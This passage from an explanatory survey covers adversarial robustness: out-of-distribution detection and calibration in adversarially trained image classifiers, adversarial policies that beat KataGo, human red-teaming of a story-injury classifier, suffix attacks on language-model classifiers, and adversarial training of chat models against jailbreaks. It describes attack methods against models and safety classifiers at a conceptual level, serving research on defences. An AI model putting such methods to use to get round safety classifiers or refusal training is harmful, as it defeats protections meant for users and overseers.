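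With full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, the average rank correlation between pairs of these tests was about 0.8, so models that did well on one usually did well on the others. This agrees with the strong correlation between norms in OODRobustBench. But the average uses absolute values, so a consistent trade-off between two tests would also raise it. The tests also included no warping or recolouring attacks, for which the pattern is least likely to hold.

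The best configuration overall was a convolutional network with standard pretraining on a large version of ImageNet, fine-tuned with TRADES. Adversarially pretrained networks came first only when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer. On two of the six datasets, the best configuration had more than 80% accuracy in all five tests. These scores aren't comparable with the much lower ones in the CIFAR-10 experiments, because the datasets are different and the ℓ∞ budget is smaller.

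## Confidence on inputs the model should not recognise

Adversarially trained models are generally less confident than standard ones, but they are usually worse at distinguishing inputs that belong to their training classes from inputs that don't. Confidence is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs only if it is lower on them than on familiar ones, and adversarial training tends to shrink that difference.

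In all the tests so far, every image belonged to one of the trained classes. Accuracy can't measure how well a model handles an image that belongs to none of them, such as a pickup truck shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, so tests on such images need other measures.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence:

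ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

Researchers normally compute expected calibration error (ECE) on images from the classes the model was trained on. A model can therefore have an ECE of zero on the CIFAR-10 test set and still be 99% confident that a pickup truck, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, is a cat.

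### Detection scores and AUROC

An OOD detector gives each input a score and accepts the input as familiar if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence, known as maximum softmax probability (MSP). Other detectors use the largest class score before softmax or measure how far the network's internal features are from those of training images. None of these requires retraining the network.

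The most common way to compare detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A small invented example has three familiar images and two unfamiliar ones, so there are six pairs to compare:

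| Invented model | Confidence, familiar images | Confidence, unfamiliar images | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 80%, 60% | 70%, 40% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| B | 47.5%, 40%, 30% | 35%, 20% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| C | 60%, 50%, 40% | 55%, 35% | 4 of 6 | 67% |

Model B is half as confident as model A on every image, but its confidence ranks the images in the same order, so it is no better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Model C's mean confidence on unfamiliar images is also lower than A's, at 45% instead of 55%, but it is worse at detecting them because its confidence on familiar images fell further.

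### Why networks can be confident far from their training data

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in 2019 that this leads to high confidence far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiply an input x by a growing number t, and it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score of each class k is

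z_k = a_k·t + b_k

for some constants a_k and b_k. Unless two classes tie for the largest a_k, one class pulls further and further ahead, and softmax turns this into a confidence that approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead of 0.1·t, confidence is 52% at t = 1, 73% at t = 10 and 99.3% at t = 50. What the input shows makes no difference.

The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks lowers confidence as inputs become stranger. It does not give the distance at which its result takes hold, however, and pixel values have a maximum, so no real picture can go arbitrarily far in any direction. Adversarial training changes the weights but keeps the ReLU functions, so the theorem applies to adversarially trained networks too.

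### Less overconfident on familiar classes

Some evidence supports the belief that adversarial training reduces overconfidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 71 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with a network of the same design that had no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the standard networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and under a PGD attack they were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. The robust models were less confident overall, and their confidence better separated right predictions from wrong ones.

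A network can be less overconfident without being better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues note that the robust models were not always better calibrated on unattacked images. They do report a much lower mean calibration error on CIFAR-10, 0.19 compared with 0.67 for standard networks, but the second figure can't be the usual ECE. If a network is right 95% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most five points, which limits the ECE of an overconfident network to 0.05. Their definition of calibration error covers a family of measures, and they may have used one that mostly reflects the confidence range where the error is largest.

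The comparison also mixes the effects of adversarial training with those of extra data, because some of the robust models used extra images and none of their standard counterparts did. Network design mattered too, since two designs had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training. One of them was hypersphere embedding, which did suspiciously well under unseen attacks in OODRobustBench. Models with these designs were underconfident when right and about as confident when wrong, much like model C in the example above.

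The robust models' confidence helped identify wrong predictions under familiar attacks, but under unseen attacks it was about as unhelpful as standard models' confidence. All of these tests used images from the classes the models were trained on, so they don't show how the models respond to anything else.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested unfamiliar images directly. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods, and ran 21 detectors on each. Keeping the network design and the training data fixed removes two common reasons for differences between models. The eight sets of unfamiliar images fall into four groups:

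- **Near:** two sets of objects that resemble ImageNet classes without belonging to them.
- **Far:** plants from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied set of web photographs.
- **Extreme:** handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothes.
- **Synthetic:** artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

Fifteen of the networks come from one series of adversarial training runs, including a control with a budget of zero. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives their AUROC, averaged over all detectors and test sets. The last column below shows how many unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones:

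| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | Mean AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | 76.19% | 3.62 | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| Control, budget of zero | 75.90% | 3.50 | 88.90% | 42.27% |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | 75.58% | 2.68 | 88.86% | 42.97% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.22% | 1.58 | 87.50% | 48.06% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.50% | 3.35 | 85.99% | 51.61% |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56.15% | 12.65 | 74.45% | 71.33% |
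| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.75% | 1.23 | 87.25% | 48.39% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69.13% | 4.80 | 83.42% | 58.99% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.94% | 8.92 | 80.26% | 65.47% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.55% | 13.28 | 70.62% | 73.24% |

All 14 networks trained on attacked images have a lower AUROC than the control. The drop is negligible at the smallest perturbation budgets but almost nine points at 4/255, the standard budget for ImageNet, where the detectors accept nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

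A small budget improves calibration, to an ECE of 1.23 at 0.5/255, but a large one makes it much worse than in the baseline. The small budgets that improve calibration also make detection slightly worse, so a good ECE on familiar images is no evidence that the model can reject unfamiliar ones.

Lower accuracy explains part of the loss in AUROC. A detector based on confidence easily mistakes a misclassified photograph for an unfamiliar image, because both tend to have low confidence. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, MSP separated correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but managed only 67.7% for misclassified images. Overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy a:

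AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong

If both parts stayed the same while accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.6%, the level at 8/255, AUROC would fall by about five points, from 85.2% to 80.3%. The same calculation gives a drop of one point for KNN, a detector that uses distances between internal features, and no drop for GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers. The measured loss averaged over all detectors is 18 points, so most of it must have another cause. Krumpl and colleagues observe that adversarial training compresses the margins between class scores, which would make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

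Choosing a suitable detector could recover some of the loss. As accuracy fell, AUROC fell steeply for confidence-based scores such as MSP, but only modestly for KNN. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. A ranking of detectors on standard networks is therefore a poor guide to which detector suits an adversarially trained network.

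Other training methods can also damage detection. The most accurate network in the collection, at 80.92%, uses a modern recipe that blends training images and softens their labels, but its mean AUROC is only 74.33%. Across all 56 networks, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of just 0.04. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the baseline's level, then decline slightly.

These averages may be somewhat optimistic for every network, because the researchers tuned several detectors on a validation set containing unfamiliar images. Someone who deploys a model will not know what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

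### Objects, textures and noise

Krumpl and colleagues report that AUROC rose and then fell in all four groups of unfamiliar images. The networks differed least on near images, which were hard for nearly all of them, and more on extreme and synthetic images, which should be easier.

For separate kinds of input, Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, provides a direct comparison on smaller images. Spratling trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times for each method, and used MSP as the detection score. Adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 8/255. Three of the test sets show real objects or surfaces, and the other four are computer-made images with no recognisable content. The table gives AUROC:

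| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 91.6% | 83.8% | 77.1% | 65.7% |
| House numbers | 96.0% | 88.4% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 89.1% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Photographs with scrambled wave patterns | 95.5% | 77.7% | 79.0% | 62.7% |
| Photographs with shuffled pixels | 92.6% | 59.2% | 70.8% | 27.5% |
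| Random blobs | 94.9% | 71.5% | 82.2% | 58.7% |
| Random noise | 87.6% | 83.0% | 93.6% | 16.3% |

Adversarial training lowers AUROC in all 14 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, AUROC falls by an average of 9 points on real objects and textures and 20 points on unrecognisable images. On CIFAR-100, the average drops are 7 and 40 points.

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector ranks most pairs the wrong way round. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network was more confident about random noise than about an ordinary test photograph in 84% of comparisons. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, and without that detail, noise or shuffled pixels may look like a smooth patch of colour. But the CIFAR-10 network had little trouble with random noise, so this can't be the whole explanation.

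### One threshold for every kind of input

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a working system needs one that is fixed before its inputs arrive. Spratling argues that this makes the usual measures too generous, and proposes a test with a single threshold for five kinds of input: clean, corrupted, attacked, novel (the real objects and textures) and unrecognisable. The threshold accepts 95% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly.

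For an image from a trained class, the system is right if it accepts the image and gives the correct label, or if it rejects an image that it would have misclassified. For anything else, only rejection is right. The overall score is the mean over the five kinds of input. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Novel | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
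| Standard | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.2% | 84.9% | 29.6% | 51.9% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| RegMixup | 93.3% | 82.2% | 14.8% | 69.4% | 90.0% | 69.9% |

Adversarial training gives by far the best result on attacked images and the worst on unfamiliar ones. The adversarially trained network accepted about 87% of the unrecognisable images and gave them a label. At a looser threshold, which accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images, it accepted almost 98% of the unrecognisable ones. Adversarial and standard training have the same mean score at that threshold, 48.1%, but for very different reasons.

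Three other detection scores gave much the same result, though all are computed from the network's final outputs. A WideResNet with 17 times as many weights did better on unrecognisable images after adversarial training (33.0%) but slightly worse on novel ones (46.3%). Spratling also tested leading robust models from RobustBench and found them better at rejecting unfamiliar images but still far from reliable.

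PixMix, which mixes training photographs with fractals and altered photographs, has the highest mean score, but its advantage may not carry over to other settings. In the ImageNet comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, two PixMix networks had mean AUROCs of 88.1% and 87.3%, slightly below the standard baseline. Training with fractals could also prepare a network unusually well for computer-made test images.

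The scores on attacked images are probably too high, because the attack was not adapted to the detector. Spratling used AutoAttack, which is designed to change the label but not to keep the confidence above a rejection threshold. The RegMixup network, for example, classified none of the attacked images correctly, so its entire score of 14.8% comes from rejecting them. An attacker who knew about the threshold could instead search for a wrong label with high confidence.

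### Attacks on the detector

Someone who wants to get an unfamiliar image past a detector can use the same search as any other attacker, but with the detection score as the target. For MSP, the attack looks for

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} max_k p_k(x + δ)

which is the highest confidence in any class within the budget. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the beginning, a picture of a fox might have a lead of zero, and so a confidence of 50%. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can move the lead by 0.96 and raise the confidence to 72%. If the threshold is 70%, the system now accepts the fox as a cat.

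The attack can also lower confidence on an input that the model should recognise. If the class "cat" has a lead of 1.5 on a picture of a cat, the model's confidence is 82%. An attack with the same budget can reduce this to 63%, so the system rejects a picture that it would have classified correctly.

Ordinary adversarial training penalises low confidence in the right label on images close to the training images. It includes no unfamiliar images, so nothing in the objective stops an attacker from slightly altering one, such as a picture of a fox, to make the model highly confident. Neither Krumpl and colleagues nor Spratling attacked their unfamiliar images, so all the detection results above are for unaltered images, which are easier to detect.

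### Training on attacked unfamiliar images

Augustin, Meinke and Hein added the missing part in 2020 with a method called RATIO. It trains on attacked images from the known classes and also on attacked images from a large, varied collection of other pictures:

min_θ E_in[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε₁} L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_out[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε₂} L(θ, u + δ, uniform) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, u is an unfamiliar picture, and the target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. The attacker makes the network as confident as possible about u, and the weight update then lowers that confidence. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Hein and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for ReLU networks in 2019, using noise images as the unfamiliar pictures.

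This explicitly trains the model to have low confidence, but only near the images in the collection. The search may also miss the worst change, as it can when measuring standard robust accuracy. In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein addressed this search problem by training networks with a provable upper limit on confidence around an unfamiliar image.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, needs no extra pictures. It treats attacked images themselves as something the model should not be sure about. As Grabinski and colleagues summarise it, clean images keep their normal labels while attacked ones should receive uniform confidence. The target changes gradually with the size of the attack:

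target = w · (correct label) + (1 − w) · (uniform), where w = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target probability for the correct class is 100% on a clean image, 41% when the attack uses a tenth of the budget, and about 10% at half the budget. This is meant to keep confidence low beyond the budget and under other kinds of attack, where ordinary adversarial training does not specify what the model should predict.

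The method relies on rejection, so its developers measured errors only on the images the system accepts, using a threshold that rejects 1% of correctly classified clean images. Spratling describes an objection by Chen and colleagues that a system can score well on this measure by rejecting a large share of slightly altered images, even though they still show a known class. An attacker could then make the system reject almost any image. Rejecting an image is much better than mislabelling it in some applications, but could be just as bad in others, such as a car's pedestrian detector.

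### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

A model should at least reject noise, but it is harder to say what it should do with an image that looks unlike the training photographs but that people can still classify. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images designed to make adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagree with each other.

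They started with four classifiers trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each image they chose two of the classifiers, f and g, and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search algorithm then adjusted the input to an image generator to minimise

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

The loss is low only when classifier f is confident that the image shows class A and classifier g is confident that it shows class B. Searching with a generator gives images that look more like photographs than a direct search over pixels would. The search produced three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people then judged the images, with ten people assigned to each one. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

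Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. This design guarantees that the four rates average 50%, because when two classifiers choose opposite labels, a person's choice matches exactly one of them.

But the rate for any single classifier could have been far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with a realistic amount of variation, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement. With one such classifier among the four, the other three would have averaged only about 38%. In the real results, none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others. Agreement stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people classified the same way, so guessing does not explain the result.

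Seventeen other models on RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, provide a better test of robust classifiers in general. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2% across models. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same images. The 14-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. Models with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

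The models' confidence also matched human confidence poorly. The 17 models scored between 0.28 and 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares both choices and confidence. Predictions based on the other people's answers scored about 0.74.

The choice of images puts the models at some disadvantage. Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, and the 17 models may share some of the weaknesses the search exploited. Nobody made a similar search for pictures on which people disagree. The participants also had to pick one of two labels, so the experiment can't identify images for which the best answer would have been "neither".

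The study included no classifiers with standard training, so it does not show whether adversarial training brings models closer to human judgement or further from it. Earlier experiments by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) suggest that it brings them closer. Using small datasets, they made similar images that standard and adversarially trained models classified differently, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model. When they searched for images that two adversarially trained models classified differently, they often found ones that people could not recognise, although both models were confident about them.

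## Go programs and language models tested on new attacks

Training a Go program or a language model on its known failures usually fixes those failures and often makes new ones harder to find. But when researchers searched the trained system again, they kept finding failures, sometimes in most of the games or test cases.

An attacker can play any legal move against a Go program or send any text to a language model. Neither system has a natural perturbation budget, so there is no small region around each training example for the min-max objective to cover. Researchers therefore test whether training on known failures protects against new ones. They test the same thing with unseen image attacks, but attackers have far more freedom against Go programs and language models.

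### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of its time, learns by playing against itself. It picks each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and about 64 visits were enough for one of the networks discussed below to play at a superhuman level.

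An earlier research project trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97% of games against a 2022 network using 4,096 visits, although it generally plays badly and loses to amateurs. Its strategy, the cyclic attack, relies on KataGo misjudging large ring-shaped groups of its own stones until the adversary can capture them.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether adversarial training could remove this weakness. Go should be a favourable case for defence because KataGo's ordinary play is far better than any human's, the attacker has a limited set of moves each turn, and novices can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack.

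Without a norm and a budget, they first had to say what "robust" means for a Go program. They used three definitions:

- **Human robustness.** Imagine an all-knowing observer who picks moments in a game at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result, the program is not human-robust.
- **Training-compute robustness.** At level p, this is the least compute that anyone needs to train an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − p of games, using no more compute per move than the program does.
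- **Inference-compute robustness.** This is how quickly the program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more.

Experiments can only give an upper limit on training-compute robustness, because there may always be a way to train an adversary with less compute. At the 50% level, the program's own training compute is always an upper limit, since a second copy of the program would win half the games. An adversary that wins most games after training with a small fraction of that compute therefore shows a serious weakness.

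In all the tests, the attacker could run the program's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it.

### Training on known losing positions

KataGo's developer had already begun a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page of example games, reports that the May 2023 network, trained this way, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without using search. When the program used search, it never lost to that adversary.

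Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended program, and its win rate went from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the compute used for the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one. The 92% figure comes from their introduction, which does not state the number of visits. Their detailed results show lower win rates when KataGo searches more:

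| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no adversarial training | 4,096 | Original | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no adversarial training | 10 million | Original | 72% | 10% |
| December 2023 | 512 | New type of attack | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained, cyclic | 65% | 13% |
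| December 2023 | 65,536 | Retrained, cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Retrained, cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained, cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | From the ninth round | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | From the ninth round | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Fresh, cyclic | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Fresh, cyclic | 4% | 5% |

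Tseng and colleagues found the new type of attack, which does not involve rings, by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on the cyclic strategy. The defended KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones needlessly, with disastrous results later in the game. Training on ring-shaped positions had not corrected this mistake.

KataGo's developer added positions from both new adversaries to the training data in February 2024. In May, after 1.4 years of adversarial training, the network still lost most of its games to another cyclic adversary.

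### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people have noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the search for attacks, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved network. Games against the adversary made up 18% of the network's training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

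Each new version of the network soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were poor at Go in general.

To test the final network, the researchers trained a new adversary that was not used in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used for the final network. Most of the network's compute, however, went into ordinary training before the nine rounds began. The rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the new adversary took 1,401, or roughly a fifth of that.

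The new adversary had found yet another version of the cyclic attack. The versions differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person would hardly notice these differences and would defend against them all the same way, but what the network had learned about one version did not reliably help it against the next.

The nine rounds of adversarial training also appear to have weakened the network's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended one. This resembles the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers, although playing well and resisting attack do not fundamentally conflict in Go.

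### What improved in Go

Defending against any fixed attack was easy. More search also helped the defended networks more than it helped the 2022 network, which still lost 72% of games to the original adversary at 10 million visits. At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network lost 56% of games and the December 2023 network lost 27%, both against adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

The fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, where further training stopped helping. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at high visit counts, so the nine rounds improved inference-compute robustness against this kind of adversary. They helped much less against the ninth-round adversary, which still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

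There is little sign that attacks began to require more compute at low visit counts. The fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended network.

None of the networks was human-robust. They made losing mistakes that amateurs can avoid almost every time, and a human expert reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

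### Other network designs and later reports

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly, entirely through self-play. A retrained adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent that shares its blind spots.

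Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. They trained a purely convolutional network and a mixed one, each with ten blocks, on a million human games. Each network then played 720 games against the original adversary, from openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and experience with KataGo suggests a new one would do considerably better.

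The weakness may still exist in current programs. In an August 2026 livestream, the Go champion Ke Jie described people beating top programs by deliberately playing chaotic moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This evidence is anecdotal. Programs remain far stronger than people in ordinary play. In July, the leading Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone head start, beat KataGo after losing the previous game badly, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

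### A text classifier under attack by people

An early experiment with language models used human attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would almost never fail in a particular way. They took a model that continues short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character gets injured. The system failed if the classifier let an injury through.

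They ran three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors first wrote failures by hand, then another language model paraphrased those examples, and finally contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested useful word changes. The time that contractors needed to find one new failure roughly doubled:

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
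| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

After this improvement, a contractor with the tool would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from about 37. Ziegler and colleagues judged the remaining failures to be milder on average, with more implied injuries and fewer explicit ones. But when they attacked the classifier themselves, they found more serious failures than the contractors had. The contractors' results therefore understated what a more skilled attacker could do.

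Most of the new attacks that succeeded against the classifier also worked on its earlier versions, so adversarial training had left these weaknesses in place rather than created them.

Adversarial training did not noticeably worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary passages. In a test on about 100,000 new story passages, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a small change. The low miss rate also depended on a very strict threshold, at which the classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless passages.

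### Transfer to modified text attacks

Ziegler and colleagues used one size of model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger models benefit more from adversarial training. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They measured attack success as the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier got wrong after the attack.

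The main attack used gradients to find a short string to append to a text. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of the pool and unaltered texts. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example takes more compute to process.

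They then changed the attack without retraining the models:

- A weaker attack that also adds text at the end. Protection carried over well at every model size.
- The original attack with the string placed 90% of the way through the text. The larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
- The original attack with the string at the beginning. No model size reliably kept its protection.

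Moving the odd string from the end of the text to the beginning undid most of the benefit of training for these models, although a person reading the text would not treat the two positions as fundamentally different problems. Larger models coped better with a modest change in the attack but not with a larger one, although the researchers ran the test with the string at the beginning only once per model because it was expensive.

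The relation with size was reversed when models were trained on a weak attack and tested on a strong one. Training on random strings lowered the gradient-based attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. For a fixed attack success rate of 2%, the relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales:

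log(attack compute) = s · log(defence compute) + c

The slope s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the compute used for adversarial training would multiply the compute needed for the attack by only √2, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their compute would more than offset the extra training. The lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender, so defence could eventually require less compute than attack, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

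Without adversarial training, model size did not reliably predict robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which compared seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, also found that size did not predict resistance to attack. Those models came from five developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size.

### From keeping a label to avoiding harmful output

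Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training of chat models usually aims to stop them from producing harmful content, whatever prompt they receive. It cannot aim to preserve a single correct label, as it can for spam filters and image classifiers, because many answers to a prompt may be acceptable.

An attack on a language model doesn't have to keep its changes to a prompt small, whereas changes to an image must be small to preserve the correct label. A harmful response is a failure even if the prompt looks nothing like those in the training data.

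Text also makes the search for bad cases harder. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack on an image can change pixel values gradually, but replacing a token swaps one embedding for another, so an attack on actual text has to try many separate replacements.

Continuous adversarial training adds the perturbation δ directly to the embeddings. The search can then follow gradients in small steps, as PGD does with pixels, which takes far less computation than searching over real text. The altered embeddings usually match no actual words, so training covers many inputs that nobody could type, and it may miss ordinary sentences that are far from the training prompts.

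Hu and colleagues argue that this second problem explains why trained models can resist an elaborate attack and still answer a harmful request that someone has merely reworded or translated. Let q be the distribution of natural prompts x together with harmful responses y. What a developer would like to minimise is the usual worst-case loss, averaged over q:

R(θ) = E_(x,y)∼q [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

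Training falls short of this because it replaces q with a fixed set of prompts that covers natural language poorly, and replaces the maximum with the worst case that a limited search can find. Hu and colleagues think most earlier work improved the search and neglected the coverage of the prompts.

### Training on generated prompts

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds prompts from a diffusion language model. Standard language models predict a response from a prompt. A diffusion model learns the two together, so it can also generate prompts that would naturally go with a given response. DAT uses these generated prompts as the starting points for continuous adversarial training:

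min_θ E_(y∼H, x∼g(x|y)) [ max_δ A(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_(x∼U) [ KL( p₀(x) ‖ p_θ(x) ) ]

A(θ, x + δ, y) = log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(refusal | x + δ)

H is a dataset of harmful responses and g is the diffusion model. A is high when the model is more likely to give the harmful response than to refuse. The second part penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions p₀ on ordinary conversations U, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a model could do well by refusing everything.

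As a simplified example, suppose the model gives the harmful response a probability of 20% and the refusal 10%. A is then log 2, or 0.69. If training changes these probabilities to 0.1% and 50%, A falls to −6.2.

Hu and colleagues set the norm limit on the perturbation to ten million, which is practically no limit, and instead limited the attack to 20 search steps for one model and 40 for the other.

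### The error bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues also prove that good generated prompts bring the training objective close to the ideal one. The proof needs a measure of how much the generator differs from natural language. Total variation, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Assume that, averaged over harmful responses,

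E_y [ TV( q(x|y), g(x|y) ) ] ≤ t

and that the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M. Then

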